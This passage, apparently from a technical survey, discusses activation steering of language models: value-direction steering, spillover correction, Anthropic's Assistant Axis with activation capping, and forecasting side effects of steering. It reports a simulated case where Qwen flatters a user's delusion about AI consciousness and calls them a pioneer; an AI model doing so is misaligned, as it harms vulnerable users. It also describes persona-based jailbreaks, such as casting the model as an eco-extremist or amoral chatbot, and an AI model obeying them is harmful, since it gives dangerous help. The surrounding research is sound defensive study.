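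The printed examples fit this reading. In one, an employee asks how to exploit clients' personal data for profit, and the scenario's four tags include innovation. With the prompt alone, Phi rejects the idea. With VIAS added, it still rejects the idea but gives a more complete answer, encouraging the employee to "think innovatively" about legal ways to raise profits. This earns the mark for innovation that the first answer missed. In all three models, the combination recovered innovation more often than any other value.

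### Steering only the values a scenario needs

If each direction controlled its own value, adding only the relevant directions should work better than adding a vector built from all 21. Mittal and colleagues tried adding only the relevant directions, without the values prompt. Full compliance was 60.2% in Qwen, 65.9% in Mistral and 61.6% in Phi, lower than with plain VIAS in every model.

That comparison isn't quite fair, because the selective version also weights the directions by how reliable they are. A weighted vector for all 21 values scored 61.9%, 63.9% and 62.6%. Compared with that, selecting only the relevant values scored two points higher in Mistral and one or two points lower in the other models.

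Selection may have failed to help because the directions did not reliably raise the values they were meant to raise. The researchers did not test this explanation, but another of their experiments suggests it. They steered along each value's direction in new scenarios written for that value, then divided the change in compliance with the intended value by the average size of the changes in the other values. A ratio above 1 would mean that compliance with the intended value rose by more than the other values changed on average. The ratio was −0.53 in Qwen, −0.14 in Mistral and 0.45 in Phi, so compliance with the intended value fell on average in Qwen and Mistral.

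These ratios probably understate the control a little. The denominator ignores the sign of each change, so random variation adds up there but tends to cancel in the numerator. With 16 scenarios per value, one changed verdict counts as six points. Even so, Qwen and Mistral show no sign of value-specific control.

The weighting may also do harm. It processes the values in order and removes from each value's direction whatever it shares with the earlier directions. For the original, nearly identical directions, the remainders were 5% to 30% of the original length. Steering with only the relevant ones lowered full compliance to between 57% and 59%, below the baseline in every model.

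Less overlap was not associated with more control either, since Phi had both the best ratio and the largest gain even though its VIAS directions still overlapped most.

### How well the judges agreed

The judge that scored these tests had also filtered the training pairs, so Mittal and colleagues rescored their main runs with Mistral Small 24B. The two judges gave the same verdict on 87.6% of the individual values, but they would often agree by chance because most verdicts are "complies". Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.54 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

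The second judge was much stricter, scoring Qwen's baseline at 44.8% instead of 60.8%. But both judges ranked VIAS with the prompt ahead in all nine main comparisons, and the same seven differences were significant under each, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the percentages.

Two people also labelled 248 values across 60 responses. They agreed more with the first judge (kappa of 0.40 and 0.43) than with each other (0.25). When people disagree this often about whether a response upholds a value, a gain of two or three points is hard to interpret.

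### Measuring and correcting spillover

VIAS is designed to find directions that overlap less. In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026) instead keep the overlapping directions and correct for the overlap when combining them. They used 1,255 climate questions from StackExchange and four values: accuracy, technology and economics, social justice, and ethics toward future generations. For each value, they averaged the difference between hidden states under a persona prompt for that value and under a neutral prompt.

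In Llama 3.2 3B, the cosines between these directions ranged from 0.54 to 0.87. Pan and colleagues attribute the overlap to a general shift toward opinionated text. This shift plays much the same role as general compliance does in PROTECT.

To measure spillover, a judge model compares each steered answer with an unsteered answer to the same question and decides which one emphasises a given value more. Ties count as half a win, so a win rate of 50% means no change.

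net steering effect = win rate on the target value − average win rate on the other values

If steering raises the target to 60% and the other values to 58%, the net effect is only 2 points.

The correction is a short piece of linear algebra. Let w list the emphasis requested for each value, and let G be the table of cosines between the directions, each scaled to length 1. Plain steering multiplies the directions by the entries of w and adds them up. The corrected version uses different multipliers:

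α = G⁻¹w

Here G⁻¹ is the matrix inverse of G. The component of the resulting push along each direction is then exactly what w requested.

Suppose two values have directions d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.8, 0.6), with a cosine of 0.8, and we want to steer toward the first value only.

- Plain steering adds (1, 0), which also moves the state 0.8 along d₂.
- The corrected multipliers are about 2.78 for d₁ and −2.22 for d₂.
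- The corrected push is about (1, −1.33), which moves the state 1 along d₁ and 0 along d₂.

### What the correction gains

The table shows average results for Llama 3.2 3B on 200 questions, with one value requested at a time.

| Directions | Target value | Other values | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona contrast, uncorrected | 55.2% | 49.4% | +5.9 |
| Persona contrast, corrected | 56.8% | 42.9% | +14.0 |
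| Classifier, uncorrected | 55.5% | 49.7% | +5.8 |

Most of the correction's gain in net effect comes from reduced emphasis on the other values. The correction raised the target's win rate by 1.6 points and lowered the others' by 6.5, so the steered answers emphasised the other values less than unsteered answers did. This raises the net effect, but a user who wants more emphasis on social justice has not asked for less on accuracy. When the target was ethics toward future generations, steering failed to raise the value, with a win rate of 48.8%, but the net effect was still +2.7 because the other values fell further.

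Human annotators also favoured the correction, though for a different reason. They judged that the steered answer emphasised the target value more in 33% of cases with the correction and 15% without it. For the other values, the figures were 14% with the correction and 12% without. These figures count only the cases where annotators picked the steered answer, so we can't tell from them whether the correction suppressed the other values.

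Extra strength might explain part of the improvement. The corrected push in the toy example is two-thirds longer than the plain one, and real pushes would also grow unless rescaled. Pan and colleagues write that more strength doesn't help uncorrected steering, but in their test on 20 questions, tripling the strength raised its net effect from −0.6 to +11.7. Still, corrected steering stayed ahead at all five strengths, and it alone brought the other values below 50%.

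Steering with the correction produced only slightly less fluent text than no steering. GPT-4o rated fluency at 4.16 out of 5 without steering, 3.98 with plain steering and 4.00 with the correction.

The gain was smaller in other models, at 2.4 points in Llama 3.1 8B (from 1.0 to 3.4) and 4.7 in Qwen2.5 7B. There was still a gain when the researchers split the four climate values into a larger set. With eight values in the 3B model, the net effect was −3.5 for plain steering and +9.0 for corrected steering. A negative net effect means that the other values rose more than the requested one.

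The classifier directions in the table's last row were nearly perpendicular from the start. Pan and colleagues call them causally inert, but in the 3B model they did as well as the uncorrected persona directions. They did no better, so their small overlap didn't help them isolate the target.

### Requests for two or three values

Requesting one value tests whether steering leaves the others unchanged. Mixed requests, which ask for several values at once, are closer to real decisions, but the correction had less effect on them. Across five mixed requests, the average net effect was +1.9 with the correction and −2.6 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

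The correction failed when the requested values had very similar directions. For social justice together with ethics toward future generations (cosine 0.87), the net effect was 3.5 with the correction and 15.5 without it. This is probably because both directions also overlap with technology and economics, so cancelling that overlap removes much of what the two requested values share.

Simply asking the model to emphasise the requested values had a net effect of +6.2 on the mixed requests. On single values, asking scored 16.9 and corrected steering scored 14.0, not a significant difference. Scores for asking depended heavily on how the instruction was worded. On 50 questions, three wordings scored 12.6, 21.5 and 29.2, while corrected steering scored 15.3.

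As with VIAS, combining a plain instruction with corrected steering worked better than either method alone. On 100 questions, the instruction scored 17.1, steering scored 12.9, and the two together scored 27.7 with the steering at half strength. The combined method's text was about as fluent as with steering alone. Steering can also use numerical weights, such as 0.7 for one value and 0.3 for another, but Pan and colleagues don't claim that slightly different weights would produce reliably different answers.

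### Steering to a person's value profile

Poole and Jahanbakhsh based the weights on real people's answers to a Schwartz questionnaire. From a representative US sample of 959, they selected 152 people with very different priorities. They then had language models write 1,501 requests for advice in which two values conflict.

For each request, a classifier scores the relevance of each of Schwartz's 19 refined values as 0, 0.5 or 1. The system multiplies each score by how far the person ranks that value above their own average, and targets the two values with the highest results. For example, if someone ranks achievement 1.2 above their average and dependability 0.3 above it, and the relevance scores are 0.5 and 1, achievement gets 0.6 and dependability gets 0.3.

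The researchers compared three ways of using the two target values. A targeted prompt names both, along with up to two relevant values that matter little to the person. Steering adds the two value directions together. LoRA-DPO trains a separate LoRA adapter for each value on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

In the table, "match" is the rank correlation between the person's priorities and the values GPT-4o-mini found in the answer. "Logic" is GPT-4o's rating, from 1 to 5, of how well the reasoning supports the advice.

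| Method | Match, Llama 3.1 8B | Logic, Llama 3.1 8B | Match, Qwen3-8B | Logic, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | 0.13 | 4.00 | 0.10 | 4.07 |
| Prompt with all 19 values | 0.29 | 3.64 | 0.40 | 2.90 |
| Targeted prompt | 0.37 | 3.81 | 0.54 | 3.49 |
| Steering | 0.34 | 3.46 | 0.34 | 3.24 |
| LoRA-DPO | 0.38 | 3.70 | 0.25 | 3.98 |
| Steering and targeted prompt | 0.48 | 3.16 | 0.54 | 2.74 |
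| LoRA-DPO and targeted prompt | 0.52 | 3.41 | 0.59 | 3.30 |

In Llama, adding steering to the targeted prompt improved the match by 0.11 and lowered the logic score by 0.65. In Qwen, it left the match unchanged and lowered the logic score by 0.74, though the researchers had tuned the steering less carefully for that model. LoRA-DPO with the prompt beat steering with the prompt on both measures in both models. However, the LoRA adapters were trained on full-length answers, while the steering directions came from short ones.

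One of the printed answers shows what a low logic score can mean. The user is offered a six-month residency to produce a series on street vendors, but taking it would mean leaving elderly neighbours and a sister with newborn twins who rely on the user's help. With steering and the targeted prompt, Llama recommends the residency but also warns that staying with the residency could mean missing the chance to create something important. Llama's advice follows the user's priorities, but its warning contradicts the recommendation.

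The judge may overstate some of these losses. On the same sample of answers from LoRA-DPO with the prompt, people rated the logic 3.88 and the judge rated it 3.41. People did not rate any steered answers.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh attribute the targeted prompt's success to selecting the values relevant to each request. Naming the values to play down may matter just as much. In a separate test, removing that part of the prompt lowered the match from 0.36 to 0.30, about the same as for the prompt with all 19 values.

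Matches were lowest for people who put self-enhancement values first. The researchers suspect this reflects the model's cautious, prosocial defaults. Steering with the prompt raised Llama's match from −0.04 to 0.34 for people whose top value was dominance, and from 0.19 to 0.59 for those who put tradition first. The gains are almost equal, so most of the gap between the two groups existed before steering.

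The method is also limited to two values at once. Adding more directions weakened the effect of each and tended to make the text less coherent, so the method cannot handle a decision that depends on four or five values.

### Whether separate directions give separate control

Using a separate direction for each value gives some separate control, but much less than you would expect from the directions' names. The correction for spillover shows that steering can favour one value over others, at least when their directions differ enough. But the nearly perpendicular directions from VIAS and from the climate classifiers show that low overlap isn't sufficient. A small cosine only means that two directions differ at one layer, and later layers can still turn them into similar changes in the answer. *Steering Geometry* also found that steering toward one value changed accuracy on others.

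Another reason for doubt is that many conflicts between values may run along a single axis. Che and Wu (2026), in *Constitutional Value Potentials*, fitted a direction to each of 16 conflicts, such as harmlessness against helpfulness or privacy against autonomy. To steer each conflict, they used the main axis of the other 15. They used a judge's scores for answers to those 15 conflicts to determine the axis and which end should favour which value.

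In Qwen2.5 7B, this shifted the judged trade-off the intended way in all eight conflicts tested. Going from the negative to the positive strength moved the answers by an average of 42.8 points on a scale from −100 to 100. This was almost three-quarters of the 59.0-point average for directions fitted to each conflict, while random directions moved the answers by 3.2 points. The eight tests probably all used nearly the same direction, because leaving out one conflict of 16 should hardly change the main axis.

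The axis seems to contrast protecting people with helping them or letting them decide. In the five models studied, the directions for the nine original conflicts involving helpfulness or autonomy had cosines of 0.33 to 0.65 with the axis. Removing a refusal direction from Qwen's hidden states left most of the axis's predictive power intact, so the axis isn't just a refusal direction. Steering toward privacy over autonomy will therefore probably make the model less helpful in other conflicts too.

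Conflicts between two protective values fit the axis poorly, with cosines of 0.00 to 0.32, so an operator would need a separate direction for them. The method was also weakest on these conflicts. Steering had only a small effect on the conflict between honesty and wellbeing. When Che and Wu used the directions from ten conflicts to predict how honesty and fairness would each relate to privacy, both predictions pointed the wrong way.

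## Keeping hidden states within a range: the Assistant Axis

Steering toward particular values requires a direction for each value, and each direction usually affects more than its own value. A developer may not need these directions if training has already given the model an acceptable character. In that case, the developer can keep the model in that character by editing its hidden states only when they leave their usual range.

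In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found a direction that separates a model's ordinary answers from the ones it gives while playing other characters. They then limited how far the hidden states could move toward the role-playing end. This cut harmful answers to one type of attack by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four tests of ability. But the direction represents a character rather than a value, and the limit probably affects more ordinary text than its description suggests.

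### Computing the axis

The study covered three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Lu and colleagues drew up a list of 275 roles, including editor, jester, oracle and ghost, with five system prompts for each. Each model answered the same 240 questions under every prompt, such as how it views people who take credit for others' work, giving 1,200 answers per role. A separate language model judged whether each answer stayed fully in character.

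The researchers averaged the hidden states over the tokens of the in-character answers to get one vector per role. They did the same for the model's default answers, which it gave with no system prompt or with a neutral one such as "Respond as yourself". At each layer, the Assistant Axis is

v = mean(default answers) − mean(role vectors)

This is a mean-difference direction, but its negative side is an average over many characters rather than the opposite of a value. Traits that belong to only a few roles mostly cancel in that average, leaving what the default character has and the typical role lacks.

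A second analysis suggests that role vectors vary most along a direction similar to this difference. Lu and colleagues applied PCA to the role vectors and found that the strongest component ran from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to professional ones, such as evaluators and consultants. The default Assistant lay close to the professional extreme. At the middle layer of each model, this component had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the Assistant Axis.

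Adding a constant multiple of the axis at a middle layer changed how readily the models dropped their identity. When Qwen was playing an economist and was asked where it came from, it normally named its developer, but when steered away from the Assistant end, it answered that it was born in São Paulo. With stronger steering, Llama and Gemma shifted into mystical, poetic prose.

### Persona drift

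Persona drift is a model's movement away from its default character during a conversation, often without anyone asking for it. To measure it, Lu and colleagues had other language models play the user in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, each lasting up to 15 turns. Coding and most writing tasks kept the hidden states near the Assistant end. Therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI moved all three models well away from it.

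Models moved furthest from the Assistant persona when users disclosed emotional distress, pressed them to describe their inner experience or asked for a specific authorial voice. They stayed close to it when users asked for checklists, technical explanations or practical instructions.

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes drift as building up turn by turn, but the measurements suggest that the latest message matters more. The content of the user's message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next answer fell on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous answer. The two accounts are hard to separate completely because each message also depends on what came before.

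A model's hidden states can also return to the Assistant range. In one conversation, the first message told Qwen to play a broker of insider information, and Qwen gave unethical advice for several turns. After a run of ordinary how-to questions, its hidden states moved back into the range, and it refused the next harmful request about half the time.

### The capping rule

Activation capping leaves a hidden state alone if it lies far enough toward the Assistant end and otherwise moves it up to a limit, τ:

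h → h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis scaled to length 1, so h · v is the state's position along it. If the position is τ or higher, the minimum is 0 and the state stays the same. If it is lower, the rule adds just enough of v to raise the position to τ, much as ConVA raises a state to a classifier's threshold.

Suppose v = (0.6, 0.8) and τ = 2.

- The state (3, 1) has position 1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6. This is inside the range, so the state stays at (3, 1).
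- The state (1, 0) has position 0.6, which is 1.4 too low. The rule adds 1.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.84, 1.12), giving (1.84, 1.12), whose position is exactly 2.

The next table compares capping with adding 1.4v to every state, including a third state that has moved further away.

| Hidden state | Position before | After capping | After a constant push |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 2.6 | 2.6 | 4.0 |
| (1, 0) | 0.6 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
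| (−2, 1) | −0.4 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

The constant push is the right size only for the second state. It moves the first, which needed no correction, and leaves the third below the limit. A push strong enough for the third would move the first even further. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and employs several of the researchers, explains capping on the grounds that constant steering risks damaging a model's abilities. Herbster and colleagues' comparison of fixed and adjusted pushes supports this.

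Capping controls only a hidden state's position along v, so two characters equally far from the Assistant on that axis keep their differences in every perpendicular direction.

### How often the limit applies

To choose τ, Lu and colleagues recorded the positions of 912,000 answers and tried limits at the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. The 25th percentile gave the best balance between safety and ability, and the average Assistant answer lies at about the same point.

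The percentiles make sense if they count down from the Assistant end of the distribution, so that only the most Assistant-like quarter of the recorded answers would meet a limit at the 25th percentile. An appendix to the paper describes the 1st percentile as stricter than the 25th, which is true only if they are counted this way. Counted from the other end, the 25th percentile would be a low floor that only the least Assistant-like quarter of answers would miss. That floor would be far below the average Assistant answer, which should be near the top of the distribution because nearly all the recorded answers came from models playing a role or displaying a trait.

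The settings that Lu and colleagues released for Qwen fit it too. *Social Priors* (2026), which used them, lists a separate limit for each of eight layers, measured along the reversed axis. Reversing the axis turns the floor into a ceiling, which would also explain the name "capping". Converted back to the Assistant direction, the limits range from 21 to 64.5, so one layer's limit would be badly wrong at another.

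If this is right, about three-quarters of the recorded answers fall below the limit, and so do many ordinary answers. If Assistant answers are spread evenly around their average, about half of them would fall below a limit set at that average. Most of those would need only a small push, so the harm may be slight. But according to Anthropic's summary, capping intervenes only when hidden states "drift beyond a normal range", and a limit in the middle of the Assistant's own answers is considerably tighter than that.

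### Harmful answers and test scores

The main safety test used 1,100 persona-based jailbreaks, which are prompts that assign the model a character likely to comply with a harmful request. One casts the model as an eco-extremist and asks how to disrupt businesses. Without steering, these prompts produced harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same requests without the persona.

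Capping one layer wasn't enough, so Lu and colleagues searched for the best range of neighbouring layers and chose layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama. With the limit at the 25th percentile, harmful answers fell by nearly 60%, though Anthropic's summary says roughly 50%. Even with the larger reduction, 26% to 35% of answers would still be harmful if the starting rates were those above.

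The researchers tested instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The chosen settings preserved performance, and some settings raised scores slightly. This result is much better than ConVA's without its gate, although the models and tests differed.

Lu and colleagues chose the layers and the limit based on results from these same jailbreaks and ability tests, which may make the trade-off look somewhat better than it would on new prompts. They also compared capped models mainly with unsteered ones. Their constant push acted at a single middle layer, while capping acted at eight or sixteen later ones, so it is hard to tell how much of capping's advantage comes from acting conditionally and how much from the choice of layers.

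### A conversation about AI consciousness

One case study follows a simulated user who becomes convinced they are uncovering a new kind of mind in Qwen. At first Qwen hedges about whether it is conscious. The user rejects the hedging, and the model's position on the axis falls as the conversation goes on. When the user mentions that relatives are worried, Qwen reassures the user that they aren't losing touch with reality and praises them as a pioneer.

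The researchers then replayed the same user messages with capping. This time Qwen continued to hedge, did not endorse the delusion and nudged the user toward healthier behaviour. Capping had similar effects in conversations where a lonely user was withdrawing from other people.

Replaying fixed messages makes the comparison controlled, but a real user would have reacted to the more cautious answers, perhaps by calming down or by pushing harder. The case studies also helped confirm the choice of settings, so they are better evidence of what capping can do than of how often it works.

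### Whether a character is a value

The traits closest to the Assistant end of the Assistant Axis include transparent, grounded and flexible, and those at the other end include enigmatic, subversive and dramatic. These traits describe manner at least as much as priorities, so the axis does not represent any one value.

The clearest evidence comes from a test of Qwen. Lu and colleagues gave the model a role, asked it an unrelated question, and then made a harmful request. When its first answer was near the Assistant end of the axis, Qwen very rarely gave a harmful answer to the second request. When the first answer was further away, the likelihood of a harmful answer depended on the role. An angel and a demon were at similar distances from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. A benevolence direction ought to separate those two roles before any others.

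Across all the roles, position on the axis correlated with the rate of harmful answers at 0.39 to 0.52, so it accounted for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation. Capping seems to reduce harm because the default character is mostly harmless, and the axis measures distance from that character.

Capping therefore preserves whatever training produced. If a model flatters users in its default character, its flattering answers lie within the normal range, so capping leaves them unchanged. Capping doesn't remove framing effects either, because a model might choose differently under two descriptions of the same triage case while remaining a typical Assistant in both.

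*Social Priors* trained four versions of Qwen3-32B on different descriptions of AI users, and all four moved away from the original model along the Assistant Axis. Capping held them closer to the model's usual character but did not change their agreement with the claims they had learned, which stayed at 0.97 or higher on average.

However, steering along the axis can change the values a model expresses. Lu and colleagues also steered base models and had them complete sentences such as "My job is to". Steering toward the Assistant end produced more completions about therapists and consultants and far fewer about religious or spiritual callings. Gemma and Llama produced more self-descriptions as friendly, kind or helpful, and Llama produced fewer as creative, curious or open-minded. An operator who caps a model's hidden states for safety may therefore unintentionally change how strongly it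 expresses tradition or self-direction, two of Schwartz's values.

Capping could still complement a value direction. Gilg and colleagues' preference direction strengthened whatever the active persona preferred, whereas capping affects which persona is active. Using both might keep a model's values steadier than using either alone, provided the default persona already has the right values.

### When the user wants another character

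Many people want a model to play a character, and capping prevents the hidden states it needs to do so. A novelist may need a cruel narrator, a trainee counsellor may want to practise with a difficult client, and a language learner may want to argue with a stubborn shopkeeper.

Capped models can still accept a role. In the insider-trading case, Qwen did so but redirected the user to ethical alternatives or declined the request. This behavior is useful against jailbreaks but unhelpful to someone writing a crime novel. Capping preserved performance on the four ability tests, but those tests don't measure fiction or role-play, the abilities it is most likely to harm. Capping probably weakens creative writing somewhat, since requests for a particular authorial voice were among the messages that caused drift.

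The operator could turn capping off for fiction, but persona-based jailbreaks also ask the model to play a character, so an attacker could present one as a story. It would be safer to treat a low position on the axis as a warning and let a separate check of the answer's content decide whether to intervene. Lu and colleagues suggest using the axis as a live signal of drift, which requires no editing of hidden states, though the signal would still respond as strongly to the angel character as to the demon.

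### Other languages and longer sessions

The direction replicates well in English. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) recomputed it for Qwen3-32B with only 30 roles and 50 questions, and their axis had a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the published one. They then translated the prompts and computed an axis for each of 30 more languages. Similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili.

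Noise explains only part of the gap, since two separate runs in Swahili matched each other at 0.886. The match was generally worse for languages with less text on the web. Chinese was an exception, at 0.621 despite its large share of web text.

The English limits transferred to other languages less well than the English direction did. In all 30 other languages, the average default state lay below the English limit, so capping would change even ordinary answers. The push would generally be largest in the languages with the least text. Yoo and colleagues measured these positions without generating capped answers, so the effect on quality is unknown. The obvious remedy would be to set a separate limit for each language, but a low limit would also restrain harmful characters less.

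They did test constant steering on a jailbreak, translated into nine languages, that tells the model to play an amoral chatbot. Steering toward the Assistant end reduced harmful assistance from 51.1% to 22.9%. At high steering strength, the English axis worked about as well as each language's own axis. These results independently support the claim that the axis affects persona-based jailbreaks, but the experiment didn't test capping.

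*ContextEcho* (2026) complicates the finding that coding keeps models stable. It examined long sessions in which 23 models from ten organisations worked as coding agents, and found substantial persona drift in some of them, mainly in how the models described themselves and in their tone. Condensing the earlier conversation to save space did not reliably remove the drift, but a single reminder of the intended persona largely restored the usual manner. The two results are compatible, because Lu and colleagues measured hidden states in chats of at most 15 turns, whereas *ContextEcho* scored behaviour in long sessions. An operator may want to try a reminder before editing hidden states.

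Researchers also disagree about how much meaning to attach to the axis. *Many Are My Names* (2026) builds a similar contrast between the Assistant and role-play, but uses it only as a measuring scale, not as the unique direction of the Assistant persona. Lu and colleagues themselves doubt that a single line captures the whole persona.

### Use in deployed models

No developer seems to have announced using activation capping in a deployed model. Anthropic presents the work as research on other organisations' open models. In its public demonstration, Neuronpedia's *Assistant Axis* (2026), visitors can chat with capped and uncapped versions of Llama 3.3 70B side by side. Lu and colleagues describe making capping a production tool as an open challenge. None of the three models they tested was a frontier model or ran with step-by-step reasoning switched on.

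The 29 November 2026 edition of Lambert's book describes character training as the core method for shaping the personalities of leading models. Character training changes the weights, so the developer doesn't have to correct hidden states each time the model runs. The book covers the Assistant Axis among methods from early research on character.

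## Effects on behaviours that were not the target

Steering toward one behaviour usually changes many others. In a test of 67 behaviours, steering toward one of them significantly changed about 22 to 33 others, even though the steering was weak enough to keep the text fluent. The experiments on values had already shown some side effects, such as the loss of knowledge when ConVA ran without its gate, VALIGN's lower accuracy on role conflicts, and spillover between values. Studies designed to measure side effects mostly use behaviours such as brevity or empathy instead of Schwartz's values, but they measure far more outcomes. They also show where side effects come from and how well an operator can predict them.

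### Measuring 67 behaviours at once

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, listed 67 assistant behaviours, such as asking clarifying questions, giving examples, showing empathy or refusing borderline requests. They computed a mean-difference direction for each from about 50 pairs of prompts. They steered only along directions that reliably changed the intended behaviour, which left 52 in each of Gemma 3 4B and 12B, and 47 in Qwen2.5 7B.

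The models answered 96 prompts, including vague requests ("Book me a flight"), coding problems and questions that might be harmful. For each direction, the researchers generated four answers per prompt at each of five strengths. A judge model scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4.

The results form a matrix with a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured one. The diagonal shows each direction's effect on its own behaviour, and the other cells show side effects. Each cell gives the total change in a score across the range of steering strengths. To calculate it, the researchers fitted a straight line to each prompt's scores as the strength increased, averaged the slopes, and multiplied the average by the width of the range. For example, if the score for giving examples rises from 2.0 to 2.3 between the lowest and highest strengths for initiative,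 the total change is +0.3.

About a third of the possible side effects were statistically significant in the smaller Gemma model, and about half were in the other two models. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, and a few exceeded a full point. For instance, steering Gemma 3 4B toward explaining its refusals clearly raised its initiative score by 1.09 points. Steering in random directions changed scores by only about 0.007 points, although this control was small.

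A single pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation in the matrix. At one end, the model takes initiative, gives examples and explains at length, and at the other it answers briefly. Most of this pattern comes from steering, since the strongest pattern in unsteered answers explained only 9% to 10% of the variation. The list of behaviours could also have contributed, because many of the 67 involve adding something to an answer.

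If a benevolence direction makes answers longer and more forthcoming, a judge will find more benevolence in them, and probably more of several other values too. Researchers could easily mistake this for successful value steering.

### Why overlap is only part of the cause

The usual explanation for side effects is that directions overlap. If overlap were the only cause, an operator could predict side effects by comparing directions.

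Cosine similarity predicts side effects poorly. In Ong's experiments, the best version of it explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects, and the best version differed between models. One reason is that cosine similarity is the same in both directions, while side effects often aren't. Steering Gemma 3 4B toward thoroughness made it disclose uncertainty more, but steering it toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours that significantly affected each other, 18% to 26% had effects of opposite sign.

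A common safety check is to compare a direction with the model's refusal direction, but Ong and colleagues found no positive correlation between this similarity and the measured effect on refusal. *The Rogue Scalpel* reports that steering even in random directions raised compliance with harmful requests from 0% to between 1% and 13%. Random directions had only a tiny effect on Ong's scores, but the two results are compatible because an average hardly moves when only a few answers in a hundred change.

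The data used to compute a direction can also cause side effects, because the contrasted examples may differ in ways unrelated to the target. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* compares seven wordings of the training prompts for the same data. The resulting directions had similar average effects on the target, but their cosine similarities ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, so much of each direction must depend on the wording. Two directions with similar effects on the target could therefore have quite different side effects.

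### Forecasting side effects from unsteered text

Ong and colleagues tried to predict the matrix using only the model's unsteered answers. They collected 1,288 to 2,039 of these per model, compared with about 128,000 steered answers for the matrix itself. The prediction requires access to the model's hidden states, so only someone who can run the weights can make it.

The forecast has two parts, both learned from the unsteered answers:

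- A linear probe rⱼ for each behaviour j predicts the judge's score from the hidden state at a later layer, four to five layers after the steered one.
- A matrix W predicts the hidden state at that later layer from the hidden state at the steered layer.

If vᵢ is the steering direction for behaviour i, then Wvᵢ estimates what the push has turned into by the time it reaches the later layer. The forecast side effect is

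forecast = (Wvᵢ) · rⱼ

Suppose v = (1, 0) and W turns it into (0.5, 1). The forecast is +0.5 for a behaviour with the probe (1, 0) and −1 for one with the probe (0, −1). Comparing v directly with the second probe gives 0, which would miss the larger side effect.

The forecast can also differ depending on which of two behaviours the operator steers, because it uses a steering direction for the steered behaviour and a probe for the other. The operator can still forecast effects on a behaviour that nobody can steer, since that behaviour needs only a probe.

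### How accurate the forecast is

For each steered behaviour, Ong and colleagues compared the forecast order of side effects with the measured order. Each forecast was made without using that behaviour's measured effects. The table shows the average rank correlation between the two orders.

| Method | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of directions | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
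| Steering direction and probe, without W | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Full forecast | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Probes applied to real steered hidden states | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Copying the most similar direction already measured | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Limit set by measurement noise | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

The full forecast predicts better than cosine similarity in every model but remains far below the limit. This result covers only the 37 to 46 behaviours that the probes could detect reliably. Across all 67 behaviours, the correlations fall to between 0.22 and 0.30.

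Most of the error comes from the probes. Replacing the estimate Wv with the real change in the hidden states helped noticeably only in Gemma 3 12B. Refitting the probes to measured side effects raised the correlation for new steered behaviours to between 0.65 and 0.70. A probe trained on ordinary text learns to recognise a behaviour. BACH-V and the agent experiments had already shown that recognising a behaviour is different from finding what controls it.

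The main result is about the sign of a side effect, meaning whether steering strengthens or weakens the other behaviour. Among the tenth of cases with the largest forecast effects, the forecast got the sign right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. Plain cosine similarity got 66% to 75% right on its own top tenth, and its difference from the forecast was within the range of chance in each model. The forecast is clearly better than cosine similarity at ordering side effects, but not clearly better at predicting their signs.

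The forecast also misses most of the large effects. The same top tenth contained only 18% to 23% of the largest measured effects, though the forecast got the sign right for at least 90% of those it caught. Flagging half of all cases would catch 62% to 69% of the large effects but leave an operator with a long list to check.

The size of a side effect depends mainly on which behaviour is measured, because some behaviours change whichever direction the operator steers in. Averaging each behaviour's responses to other directions identified the largest effects better than the forecast did, but it requires an existing matrix of those responses. The length of Wv gives a rough advance estimate of a direction's total side effects, and its rank correlation with the measured total was 0.51 to 0.79. In the smaller Gemma model, the correlation may partly reflect differences in steering strength.

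All of these results depend on the judge model's scores. A second judge model agreed closely with the first, but the evidence from people is limited. One of the researchers rated 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, and their ratings agreed with the judge's well enough to reach the planned threshold on only four.

The forecast may also save less work than one would expect from the numbers. An operator has to generate steered answers anyway to confirm that a direction changes the intended behaviour, and a judge could score those answers for side effects. The forecast seems most useful for discarding bad candidate directions before any steered answers are generated.

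### Choosing the least damaging edit

Another approach is to change the edit itself. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, look for the edit that turns a hidden state far enough toward the target while disturbing other features as little as possible. If h is the state before steering and x the state after it, both scaled to length 1, the collateral damage is

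damage = (x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h)

The matrix Σ is computed from the model's hidden states on ordinary text. It measures how much those states use each direction and which components tend to occur together. Moving a state along a heavily used direction counts as more damage than moving it the same distance along a rarely used one.

Suppose h = (1, 0, 0), the target direction is (0, 0, 1), and the steered state must have a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the target. Suppose also that the second and third components tend to rise together in ordinary text, so Σ has 1s on its diagonal, 0.5 in the two entries for that pair, and 0 elsewhere.

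- Rotating h straight toward the target gives (0.8, 0, 0.6), with a damage of 0.40.
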